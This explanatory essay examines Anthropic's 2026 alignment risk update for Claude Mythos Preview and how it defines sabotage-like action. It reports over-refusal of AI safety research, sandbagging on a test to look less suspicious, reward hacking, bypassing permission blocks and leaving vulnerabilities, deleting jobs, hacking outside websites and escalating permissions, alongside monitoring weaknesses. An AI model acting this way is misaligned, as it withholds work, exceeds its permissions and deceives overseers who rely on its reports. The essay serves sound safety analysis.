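# Anthropic's alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview: the threat of sabotage-like actions by an AI model inside an organisation

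## The report, the model and the terms needed to read it

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, a system trained on text that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The AI company Anthropic built it and gave a small number of outside organisations access in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April and corrected three days later, assesses whether the model, acting on its own inside an organisation that relies on it, might do things that make serious harm more likely later. In practice, that organisation is Anthropic itself. Its staff use the model to write code, help train other models and work on the company's own security, so if the model tended to misbehave, it would do so close to where its successors are developed.

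### The model and where it works

A system card is the document Anthropic publishes with a new model to record what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes it as the most capable model Anthropic had trained, well ahead of the previous best, Claude Opus 4.6. The largest worry was computer security. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws for which no fix yet exists, in major operating systems and web browsers. Attackers could use that skill as well as defenders trying to fix the flaws. Anthropic therefore kept the model off general sale and offered it to partners that maintain important software infrastructure, on terms that restrict them to cybersecurity work.

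Anthropic limited the model's release largely because of what people might do with it. The April update assesses a different risk, that of actions the model might take unprompted. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision to limit the release did not stem from the company's safety policy.

Anthropic used the model much more freely inside the company. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. This was the first time Anthropic had held such a review before widespread internal use, and it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff then used the model for coding, data generation and other "agentic" jobs, in which it receives a goal and takes many steps towards it by itself, running commands and editing files. A person follows some of this work closely, while other work proceeds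 with little human interaction. Anthropic judged the model highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. Two months earlier, it had described Opus 4.6 in nearly the same words, but for tasks that would take hours.

Anthropic says its staff usually review the model's output because they know its common faults: insecure code, oversold research results, and simple mistakes that make a safety measure look worse than it is. Even so, the company wrote that Mythos Preview has the opportunity to perform most of the actions under assessment, and that limits on its access cannot by themselves rule out any of the routes to harm. Anthropic excluded use by outside customers from the assessment because there are so few of them.

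"Mythos Preview" covers a series of versions that behave differently. Anthropic kept training the model after the first internal release, partly in response to what staff saw it do. Most of the test results in the system card come from the final version, but some of the most troubling episodes involve earlier ones.

### Risk reports and the policy behind them

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The company rewrote it completely in February 2026 as version 3, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) was in force when the April update appeared. Version 3 added a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must identify the threats it takes seriously, set out the evidence on what its models can do and tend to do, describe the protections in place, and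 estimate the risk that remains despite them. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then pass it to the company's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, and publishes Risk Reports covering the whole company on a regular schedule. The *Risk Report* (2026) from February, the first under the new policy, covers models that only staff can use as well as those on sale. It discusses the models' properties, security controls and other safeguards, and gives an overall rating for each category of danger. The four categories are known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, the automation of research, and sabotage by AI models.

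Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose the term "risk report" for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* because "safety case" might imply that the company had shown its risk to be below a level fixed in advance. They meant only to describe the level of risk as they saw it, and these documents do not set a level that the risk must stay below.

If Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report, the policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but treated the release as one that called for such a discussion. It covered weapons and automated research in the system card and misalignment in a separate document, the April update. The update therefore revises one chapter of the February Risk Report for one new model, although Anthropic also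 calls it a "risk report" in its opening line.

The pilot report, on Claude Opus 4, came out on 28 October 2025. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 10 February 2026, the first full Risk Report later that month, and the Mythos Preview update on 7 April. The first two predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Under the older policy, Anthropic had to write a case about misalignment only once a model crossed a certain threshold of research ability. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its running log of policy changes, confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder, and the company had promised such reports for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

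Anthropic revised the policy in May 2026, refining its approach to off-cycle updates on individual models, such as the April update. Anthropic (2026) now lists version 3.4, effective 8 July, as the latest.

### Vocabulary

Affordances are what a model is able and permitted to do in its working environment. They include the tools it can call, the credentials it holds, the code it may change and the computing power it can use. Mythos Preview can use Anthropic's computing resources in its work but has no permission to manage who gets access to what.

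Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers intend, whether or not its actions cause harm. Suppose a house-sitter reads the owners' letters and puts them back exactly as they were. The owners have lost nothing, but they still wouldn't want her to house-sit again.

Propensity means how inclined a model is to attempt something, as distinct from whether it can. Nearly every cashier could steal a banknote from the till, but very few do, so an employer learns little about theft by testing who can open it. Anthropic built the April update around this distinction, estimating separately whether Mythos Preview would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would get past the company's defences.

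The terms "environment" and "episode" come from training. A model first learns from a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, in part by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An environment is the artificial setting for a task, together with its scoring rule, and an episode is a single attempt at the task.

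Reward hacking is getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended, which is possible because the score only approximates what the trainer wants. A model asked to write a working program may instead write one that just returns the answers the automatic tests look for. It may finish only the part of a task that counts towards the grade, or state a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepts it. This behaviour can persist after training and appear in real work. Anthropic saw some reward hacking while training Mythos Preview, of a kind it had seen in earlier models. It believes it has reduced the direct effects but not eliminated them.

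A model like Mythos Preview can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. This text is called its chain of thought, and Anthropic's monitoring software scans it for signs of trouble. Models leave things out of this text, and Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning there. But Anthropic believes that the model seems to need the written text to solve hard problems, which take many steps that each depend on the one before. The model is therefore unlikely to form an elaborate plan that never appears in its chain of thought, though a simple one might well escape notice.

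Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. The April update considers two forms of it. A model could sandbag on its work, for instance by giving safety research less than its best effort, which would be harmful in itself. It could also sandbag on a test to look less capable than it is, which would weaken the evidence behind the whole assessment. Anthropic found one small instance of the second form. In a test of AI research skill, Mythos Preview had several submissions to choose from, all of them unfairly good, and deliberately picked one with a lower score to appear less suspicious.

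### The four findings, the verdict and the redactions

Anthropic put its core findings on the first page of the April update:

1. Mythos Preview appears to be the best-aligned model the company has released. Like Opus 4.6, it can still take worrying steps to get round an obstacle that stands between it and a finished task.
2. It is significantly more capable than any earlier model, and people use it with more autonomy. Its skill in software engineering and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions.
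3. Anthropic's monitoring has improved since the release of Opus 4.6, and so has its alignment assessment, the set of tests and reviews of real use by which it looks for misaligned behaviour.
4. During development the company found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It does not think they pose significant safety risks with a model at this level, but it considers the same standard of rigour insufficient for more capable ones.

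One of those errors illustrates the fourth finding. Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought out of the scoring in reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to make it look good. In about 8% of episodes, a technical fault gave the scoring code access to the chain of thought. The same fault had affected Opus 4.6.

The report concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic warns that it believes it will have to speed up its work on protections to keep risks low. The rating is no longer current, because in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

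Outsiders cannot check all of the report's reasoning because Anthropic redacted parts of the public version. Anthropic said that some passages would make misuse easier and that others would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Footnotes mark many of the redactions. Several are in the account of how Anthropic trains its models. Another covers a detailed description of known weaknesses in the monitoring system. Anthropic withheld this description partly to keep it out of the training data of future models, which could learn from it how to avoid being caught.

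The full text is available to Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team, which looks for holes in such arguments, and to the company's technical employees more broadly. Anthropic also promised it to some external reviewers, and it asks all reviewers, internal and external, to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. The external review was voluntary, because Anthropic's policy requires one only when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview does not cross that threshold.

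## Stating the threat: an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation

In April, Anthropic set out to assess the threat that an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation could autonomously use that access to "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with that organization's systems or decision-making", making serious harm more likely later. Anthropic's example is a model that alters the results of AI safety research. The threat does not include a person misusing a model.

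The threat requires a model with considerable access. A model with permission to change a company's software can do a great deal of harm, while a chatbot that answers questions on a shop's website can do little. Anthropic's example of heavy use is a model that writes much of an organisation's critical code.

An AI model may tamper with a system or a decision. For instance, it could leave a security hole in the program that guards the company's servers, or it could write a misleading summary of a safety test so that managers approve a model they would otherwise have held back. With the misleading summary, every program would still work, and a security scan would not detect the problem.

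Anthropic's definition of the threat covers an action only if it makes some later, serious harm more likely. A model that deletes an engineer's afternoon of work has misbehaved, but the deletion falls under the definition only if it has that effect. In February, Anthropic called the threat "sabotage" and the later harm "catastrophic outcomes". Its April definition omits the word "sabotage" and refers to "significantly harmful outcomes", which could include much smaller harms.

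The definition turned out to be too narrow in one phrase, which covers tampering with "that organization's" systems, meaning those of the organisation that uses the model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 assessment, the blogger thezvi pointed to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times. In three incidents they hacked real websites that did not belong to Anthropic. Anthropic cited its uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations when it explained the higher risk rating it gave in August. Such cases fit better under the April update's longer statement of the threat, which lists the exploitation of security vulnerabilities without specifying whose.

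### Harm in two stages

In February, Anthropic stated that none of the routes to harm it had studied would directly cause mass deaths or anything similarly bad. Instead, the model's actions would create the conditions for a later catastrophe. In the April version, more powerful future AI systems would start that catastrophe.

Suppose a model is running an experiment on whether a new training method makes AI systems more honest. The method doesn't work, but the model changes a few figures so that it seems to. Nobody is hurt at the time, and the company adopts the method. Two generations later, a much stronger model trained with it deceives the people in charge of it and does enormous damage. The first model took no part in the damage, and by then its forged figures may be more than a year old.

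Anthropic said it found studying the earlier stage more productive. It expects that nearly all of the catastrophic risk would have to pass through one of the intermediate outcomes it lists, or a similar one that the same protections would address. A company can also search today's logs for a forged experiment, which it cannot do for a future model's actions. It may have time to repair the damage, for example by repeating the experiment once staff learn that the figures were false. Anthropic relied on such delays in February, when it judged that most routes would take at least a few days to become irreversible.

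The drawback is that the link between the stages gets little scrutiny. For each route, Anthropic described in a few sentences how the act might lead to disaster, but it did not estimate how often a successful act would do so. An outside reader can examine the evidence on whether a model would forge an experiment, but must largely rely on the company's judgement of how much a forged experiment would matter.

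Anthropic's policy has a category for this threat, which the company called "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" in February. It covers models that an organisation relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals by themselves and conceal what they are doing. It must be plausible that such a model could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely. The April threat statement does not include the word "irreversibly". Anthropic says irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody notices, presumably because staff who found a planted flaw could remove it before it caused harm.

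AI that could do the work of whole research teams might upset the balance of power between countries even if every model did exactly what its developers wanted. This threat from automated research is different from the sabotage threat, which requires a model to act against its developers' wishes and can arise well before any model can replace a research team.

By February, Anthropic thought some of its models already met the description of the sabotage category. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic commits at this threshold only to giving details of its models' capabilities and its monitoring practices, whatever its competitors do. It recommends that the industry as a whole also make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. In February, Anthropic believed it had made such an argument. The July version of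 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) renames the category "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The company expects to keep meeting the recommended standard but does not guarantee it, since AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

### The 50% yardstick

Many acts could make a catastrophe slightly more likely. Anthropic prioritised those that would cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of major harms. A footnote gives the example of "a 50%+ proportional increase in the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe".

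A proportional increase is relative to the existing chance. If the chance of such a catastrophe without any sabotage were 4%, to use an invented figure, a 50% proportional increase would raise it to 6%, not 54%.

In February, Anthropic concluded from this figure that the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that from the catastrophe risks themselves, meaning the dangers in its chapter on automated research, which include humanity losing control over civilisation entirely. Expected harm is the chance of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. If a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm, a 4% chance of it gives an expected harm of 4 units. If sabotage raises the chance to 6%, the expected harm rises by 2 units, which is half of the original 4.

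The same result holds for any starting chance. If the chance is p, the harm is H and the proportional increase is r, the sabotage adds r × p × H to an expected harm of p × H. The ratio of the two is r, or one half when r is 50%. Anthropic could therefore rank sabotage close to its gravest concerns without agreeing on how likely those were. It needed a method of that kind, because it also reported in February that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for the automated-research threat. (In the main text it described the potential impact of sabotage as "nearly as big" as that of the other threats, which is generous for one half. But 50% was meant as the lower end of the range.)

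A ratio doesn't show how large the risk is. A rise from 0.4% to 0.6% and a rise from 20% to 30% both meet the yardstick, but the second adds fifty times as much to the chance of disaster. The calculation also assumes that the sabotage has already happened. If the chance of that were 1 in 100, the 2 extra units in the example would fall to 0.02. This is how Anthropic can treat the threat as one of its most serious while rating the present risk "very low".

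Anthropic also did not explain how to tell an act that raises the chance of catastrophe by 50% from one that raises it by 5%. thezvi made a related complaint about the August assessment, in which Anthropic defined risk as the total expected harm from all misaligned computations. He accepted that the definition was true but did not know how to calculate the total or use it. The April yardstick is less ambitious and easier to defend as a rough indication of how serious an act would have to be, but nobody could use it to sort real incidents.

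### How likely, and why it comes first

Anthropic gave no probability for the threat. It described two cases and said the likelihood depends on what models can do and how people use them.

In the safer case, models cannot reliably do complex technical tasks, and people use them only where they heavily review and rework the output. Anthropic would then consider serious impact very unlikely. In the more dangerous case, models routinely do important technical work with very little oversight, as senior technical employees do. In February, Anthropic called serious impact "highly plausible" in that case. In April, it wrote only that the likelihood would be "higher", presumably than in the safer case. How much higher would depend on how prone the models were to harmful behaviour and how closely the organisation watched them.

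Mythos Preview fits neither description, because its reliability and the supervision it gets vary by task. Anthropic did not say where the model falls between the two cases when it stated the threat, so readers have to judge that themselves.

The best evidence on how much people review comes from February and concerns the previous model, Opus 4.6. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run software, usually asks users before it runs a command they have not approved in advance. Anthropic found this check weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Its explanation was that users grow less careful because almost every command they see is harmless. Most users also let the tool change code and run simple commands without asking them. However, Anthropic reported that Claude did not commonly do any critical part of the company's research without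 frequent human participation and review.

In February, a person was normally involved in the process but did not necessarily read every line. Mythos Preview is more skilled and autonomous, which makes it more like the senior employee.

Anthropic gave two reasons for making the threat a priority. First, the potential harm is in the range of the worst risks the company worries about. Such harm is at least plausible once AI is roughly as capable as Anthropic's own research scientists, because organisations would probably let such models work with very little oversight. Second, Anthropic expects that working on this threat now will give it early experience with problems it will need to solve for other risks.

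The first reason concerns models that did not yet exist in February. Anthropic had asked 16 of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher, given three months' work on the surrounding tools, and none thought so. The company was preparing for a threat before its own condition for considering the threat plausible had been met, which is sensible when a warning may come late or not at all.

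These reasons cover most of the criteria Anthropic set in February for choosing which threats to prioritise. Under one of the remaining criteria, attacks that have rarely happened or done little damage get lower priority unless AI is likely to change the pattern. Anthropic did not make this historical comparison when it stated the sabotage threat. Human insiders would have been the obvious comparison, since companies and governments have long experience of employees who abused their access.

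### Which organisations count

In February, Anthropic named AI developers and governments as examples of powerful organisations, but in April it wrote only "powerful organizations". It also assessed six routes to harm instead of eight, leaving out the two that ran through organisations other than Anthropic.

One threat was research sabotage at other AI developers with the resources to train leading models. The other was "decision sabotage" within major governments, where a model would help determine what information and ideas reach important officials, and would use that position to gain more access for itself or further some other interest of its own. Anthropic thought governments accounted for a large majority of the risk from use outside leading AI developers.

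For each route, Anthropic estimated how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest single act would be. It then rated its reasons for thinking that the route would not lead to catastrophe:

| | Research sabotage at other AI developers | Decision sabotage in major governments |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of misbehaviour needed | Varied | High |
| Difficulty of the hardest act | Varied | Moderate |
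| Reassurance from the model's lack of inclination | Moderate | Strong |
| Reassurance from monitoring | Moderate | Weak |
| Reassurance from limits on use | Weak | Moderate |

The argument about inclination is stronger for governments because, to sway one, a model would have to slant what it told many people on many occasions. Anthropic saw no sign of the consistent goals this would require, and considered that largely sufficient to rule out the risk. It made an exception for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an adversary plants in the model. Anthropic knew of no successful attack of this kind, but it could see little of how governments used its models, so it could not easily test the models in realistic conditions.

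For both routes, its only evidence that models would behave the same way outside Anthropic was "a few very lightweight assessments". In those tests, the models tended to view Anthropic and its leadership more positively than they viewed other leading developers, but not so much that they were inclined to sabotage a rival.

The limits on use also differ. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to build competing leading models with its tools, but privacy protections make the rule hard to enforce. With governments, it relied on their caution about new technology and on AI's lack of a reputation for reliability, both of which can change. Anthropic recognised this by listing as an assumption of its February assessment that no major government relies on Claude heavily enough for it to sway high-stakes decisions. Credible evidence that a major government that uses Claude was relying this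 heavily on any language model would call the assessment into question.

The monitoring ratings are harder to follow. Anthropic rated monitoring as moderate for AI developers and weak for governments, but it supported both ratings with almost the same sentence and did not explain the difference. It said that it can see much less at other organisations than within its own, but that those organisations would have a fairly good chance of noticing something odd in the model's written reasoning or its clumsy behaviour. Perhaps AI researchers are more likely to recognise a sabotaged experiment than officials are to recognise slanted advice. Even so, "moderate" looks high, because Anthropic acknowledged in the same assessment that it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside customers, beyond ordinary channels through which people could choose to report a problem.

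Anthropic concentrated on use inside the company for four reasons. Its models are likely to receive many of their most powerful affordances there first. Goals that would help a model achieve almost any other goal, such as self-preservation, are most likely to become prominent there, because that is where people train, modify and replace it. Large amounts of computing power are also easiest to reach from inside the company, and sabotage there could most change the course of AI development. These are good reasons for starting with Anthropic, but they don't show that the risk elsewhere is small.

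In April, Anthropic set outside use aside on a different ground: without a general release, Mythos Preview had few outside customers.

This threat depends on how powerful an organisation is and how much access it gives the model, so the number of customers is a poor guide to it. According to ITPro, the partners who received the model in April included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. These few partners run much of the world's computing infrastructure, and two of them develop their own AI models. The terms limiting them to cybersecurity work probably reduced the risk more than their small number did, though even that work can bring a model close to sensitive systems. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, pointed to behaviour in the system card such as searching for credentials and escalating permissions. They regard such failures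 as especially relevant to businesses and critical infrastructure.

The reason given in April stopped applying later that year, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general customers. ITPro reported that Fable 5 hands over to an older model, Opus 4.8, when it detects a potentially high-risk use. This protects against people who want to misuse the model, but it is much less clear that it would stop the model itself from tampering with a customer's systems during an ordinary job. thezvi's review shows that by August the list of routes was back to eight and again included other AI developers and major governments.

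Selling a model widely also changes which evidence Anthropic can rely on. Evidence about the model's inclinations remains useful wherever the model works, provided it behaves there as it does in tests, but Anthropic's internal monitoring does not extend to customers' organisations. An assessment of outside use must therefore rely much more on the claim that the model would not attempt sabotage.

The case for looking inside Anthropic first has held up better. In August, Axios reported that the company had no plans to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than the best Mythos model. Any risk from Model 2's access to an organisation's systems is therefore a risk at Anthropic.

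## Deciding which actions count: sabotage-like action, misalignment, mistakes and misuse

Misalignment is a property of a model, but the threat Anthropic assessed in April consists of actions, so a misaligned model may never do anything that counts as part of it. This can happen because nobody gives the model the access it would need, or because its faults have little to do with anyone's systems.

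Many of these faults are ordinary. Anthropic's examples of possible sources of misalignment in April included flattering users, writing programs that just return the answers a test expects, and misjudging which requests to refuse after training on an unbalanced mix of examples. Claude had recently been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research, which the company traced to certain stylistic features of the requests. Such refusals slow safety work, but they fall outside the threat because they happen in the open and the model doesn't tamper with anything.

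By August, Anthropic was applying the term misalignment to single pieces of a model's reasoning instead of to the model as a whole. The new definition, quoted by thezvi, concerns "a specific computation" that a model carries out in a particular setting. The computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or contrary to the model's constitution. This holds even if nobody can see the computation and the output looks harmless. Under this definition, a model's reasoning can be aligned on one task and misaligned on the next, but misalignment still describes what happens inside the model rather than its actions.

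### The four tests

Anthropic's April definition, together with the paragraph that explains it, contains four conditions, though the company did not number them:

1. The model acts autonomously.
2. The action is contrary to Claude's constitution, or "otherwise expected to be self-evidently undesirable".
3. The model works through its access to an organisation, by exploiting, manipulating or tampering with the organisation's systems or decision-making.
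4. The action raises the risk of significantly harmful outcomes later.

An action that meets all four is a sabotage-like action. The April update has no name of its own for the category.

A model can act autonomously while doing a task someone gave it, and nearly everything Mythos Preview does at Anthropic begins with a task from a member of staff. A harmful step counts as autonomous if that person did not ask for it. For example, an engineer who wants the company's tests to run faster has not asked the model to remove the security check that slows them down.

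Claude's constitution is the public document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants its models to have, including honesty. The words "self-evidently undesirable" cover conduct that the constitution does not address, but Anthropic did not explain to whom it must be evident. Whistleblowing is an awkward example, because a model that sends evidence of its employer's crimes to a regulator has used its access without permission, yet many people would approve. Anthropic said in April that it had deliberately not tried to correct this behaviour, because it had not studied the causes closely enough to do so in a principled way.

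thezvi raised a similar objection to the August definition. Breaking a law or departing from the constitution can be justified if the reasons are good enough, he argued, and in some situations every available option does one or the other. He would count only conduct that a reasonable person still found unjustified on reflection. That is a sensible amendment, though it leaves the same people arguing about the same regulator. Anthropic itself conceded in a footnote that it may be hard to tell whether some reasoning is misaligned even with tools that could read it perfectly.

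The access condition excludes most of the harm a chatbot might do to the person it is talking to. A single act need not meet the condition about later harm on its own. Anthropic's list of routes includes careless-looking work that would do serious damage only if the model did it very often, so Anthropic is sometimes assessing a pattern of behaviour.

### Intended harm and side effects

Anthropic counts a misaligned action "whether or not the increase in risk is intended by the model". The action itself must be misaligned, but the increased risk of a later disaster can be a side effect.

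Suppose a caretaker wedges open a locked fire door because he is tired of walking round the building. He doesn't want to let burglars in, but he knowingly breaks a rule for his own convenience. If burglars use the door that night and steal the computers, his good intentions towards the owners don't undo the loss. If he had turned the key as he should and the worn lock had failed to catch, the same computers might have been stolen, but he would have made an honest mistake.

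The side-effect clause matters in the April assessment because the worrying behaviour that Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview consisted mostly of excessive steps to finish an assigned task. The company found no evidence of a hidden goal behind these steps. If the definition had required an intention to raise the risk, it would have excluded nearly all of this behaviour.

thezvi complained that Anthropic's threat model, as restated in August, concentrates on intentional harm and neglects harm that an AI causes incidentally while pursuing something else. The wording doesn't bear this out. Among the August definitions that he himself summarises is one for harm-inducing computations, and it covers harm that is not intended. His criticism has more force against the exclusion of mistakes.

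### Honest mistakes and misuse

In April, Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes" (its quotation marks) but did not define the term. By elimination, an honest mistake must be a failure of skill or knowledge that the model makes while doing something it was entitled to do.

Some real behaviour is hard to classify as either an honest mistake or a misaligned act. Anthropic mentions two incidents in which Mythos Preview "inadvertently" deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and in the same sentence calls them a clear violation of what the user intended. The behaviour of a later model, Mythos 5, seems neither quite honest nor quite deliberate. According to Anthropic's account, as quoted by Rep. Casar's office, the model recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were simulated.

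The exclusion still applied in August, when it also covered sloppy code. thezvi thinks this leaves out too much. He points to failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, the harm from these failures was mostly incidental, and included harm to OpenAI's own training process. He also passes on an argument by Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher, that a model that is careless when it starts a group of subordinate agents or trains a new model can create something misaligned without being misaligned itself.

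It is reasonable to treat mistakes separately. Innocent bugs aren't deliberately concealed, and they are no more likely to appear where they would do the most damage. Ordinary testing and review can therefore catch many of them, whereas a search for misaligned acts has to allow for concealment. But because mistakes are excluded, a rating of "very low" covers only the dangerous holes in Anthropic's safeguards that come from misaligned acts, not the overall chance that Mythos Preview leaves one.

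The threat excludes intentional misuse, although Anthropic counts cooperation with misuse as a form of misaligned behaviour in its tests. A model that helps a criminal too readily therefore has a fault that belongs in an alignment assessment, but the crime itself falls outside the threat because the criminal planned it.

In data poisoning, by contrast, a person corrupts the material a model learns from so that the model misbehaves later. Anthropic includes poisoning among the possible sources of misalignment. Because the poisoned model acts without further instructions, its actions can meet the autonomy condition even though a person planned them.

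### How the wording changed between October and April

In the pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) used "sabotage risk" as shorthand for the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. It chose the word "sabotage" to distinguish these actions from misalignment in general, which also includes flattery and writing programs to fool tests. It also wanted to avoid the term "loss of control", which means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Anthropic expected any loss of control to happen through sabotage, but thought sabotage could also lead to other catastrophes.

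In everyday English, sabotage is deliberate, but in February Anthropic broadened the term to include actions a model takes "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". The model might pursue such goals persistently or only occasionally, or it might make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations".

Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 defines sabotage in the same words as the Mythos Preview update, but its evidence was narrower than that definition. Anthropic wrote that it focused primarily on whether the model had dangerous goals that it pursued consistently across a wide range of interactions. Finding no such goals would reveal little about how often a well-meaning model breaks something important.

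The word "sabotage" does not occur in the text of the April update. Anthropic replaced its earlier term for one route, "targeted sabotage" of safety research, with "targeted undermining". It also replaced "intentional sabotage of training", a phrase in the Opus 4.6 report, with "intentional corruption of training data". It gave no reason for the change. In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, a team with two members from Anthropic, still wrote of models "sabotaging code".

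| | Pilot report, October 2025 | Risk Report, February 2026 | April update, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the threat | "Sabotage risk" | "Sabotage" | None |
| Actions covered | Misaligned autonomous actions | Autonomous tampering, whether inadvertent or in pursuit of dangerous goals | Actions contrary to the constitution or self-evidently undesirable, whether or not the model means to raise the risk |
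| Innocent mistakes | No separate rule in the statement of scope | Included, in particularly high-stakes situations | Excluded |
| Human intent | Excluded where people's intentional harmful acts are central | Harm must come from AI acting autonomously | Intentional misuse excluded |
| Main question about the model | Does it have consistent dangerous goals? | Does it have dangerous goals, including intermittent ones? | How prone is it to the behaviour of concern? |

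The last row shows a change in wording. In February, Anthropic wrote that the likelihood of serious impact would depend partly on how far AI models had dangerous goals. In April, it replaced this with how prone they were to "the relevant concerning behaviors". Researchers can count visible behaviours, but they have to infer goals.

In its April summary, Anthropic still judges that Mythos Preview has no dangerous coherent goals of the relevant kind. It now adds that it has seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

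The April changes narrow the category by removing mistakes and make it much clearer that recklessness is included. The February and April ratings therefore cover slightly different sets of events. The August assessment kept the April formula. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about that assessment, quotes a threat statement identical to April's and a list of routes, three of which have the word "undermining" in their names.

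### Six cases

The table applies the four April tests to six cases. The last column distinguishes Anthropic's own verdicts from those inferred from its wording.

| Case | Autonomous? | Misaligned act? | Works through access? | Raises later risk? | Does it count? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-faith bug in safety code | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly | No | Anthropic's exclusion of honest mistakes |
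| Backdoor an employee asked for | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes | No | Inferred from the exclusion of misuse |
| Flattery of a user | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Usually not | No | Anthropic's in the pilot; inferred for April |
| Permission block bypassed, leaving a lasting weakness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anthropic's |
| Safety experiment deliberately reversed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anthropic's |
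| Traits passed to a successor through ordinary outputs | No separate act | No | No | Possibly | No | Anthropic's |

A model might write a filter to keep dangerous text out of training data but accidentally reverse a comparison, so that the filter lets through the text it was supposed to block. This accident could have counted as sabotage under February's wording. It does not count under April's, although the same code would count if the model had written it that way on purpose.

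A backdoor is a concealed way into a system. If an employee who plans to steal from the company asks the model to build one, the employee is misusing the model, though the model may also be at fault for agreeing. If the employee had asked for an ordinary login page and the model had added the backdoor unprompted, it would not be misuse.

Flattery normally doesn't count as sabotage-like action, because telling someone that his novel is a masterpiece does not tamper with any organisation. In the pilot, Anthropic listed sycophancy, the technical name for flattery, as out of scope. In April the company mentions it only as a kind of misalignment, so whether it counts there depends on the tests, and flattery can sometimes meet them. For example, a manager deciding whether a new model is safe to release might be using an AI that flatters her by saying her doubtful evidence is excellent. This could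 well count, because the AI has influenced an important decision by misleading the person who makes it.

Suppose a model cannot save a file because it lacks permission to write to a folder, so it opens the folder to everyone, saves the file and leaves the folder open. Anthropic thought it possible, though unlikely, that the most extreme cases of Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour could have side effects that amount to one of the routes to harm. Its own example is a workaround that leaves a permanent vulnerability. The permanence matters because a model that closed the folder a second later would still have broken a rule, but it would be much harder to argue that it had made a later catastrophe more likely.

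The clearest case is a model tampering with a few experiments "in ways that predictably reverse the outcome", as Anthropic describes it. Altering the results of safety research is the only example in Anthropic's definition. Lynch and colleagues produced something close to this in simulation, where AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Their results show that models will do this in a constructed setting, but not how often they would do it at work.

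Developers often train a new model partly on text that an older one wrote, and the new model can pick up the older model's traits as well as the content. In notes to an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi describes an experiment in which a model trained to prefer owls produced sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any numbers associated with owls and trained a second model on the rest, and it came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both models descended from the same base model, as successive models from one company may well do.

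A misaligned model could therefore pass on its faults just by doing its assigned work. Anthropic does not count this under its route on poisoned training data, because the harm does not come from a misaligned action by Mythos Preview. It compares this to a future model becoming misaligned for the same reason that Mythos Preview did. It also expects the people working on the alignment of future models to account for such transfer.

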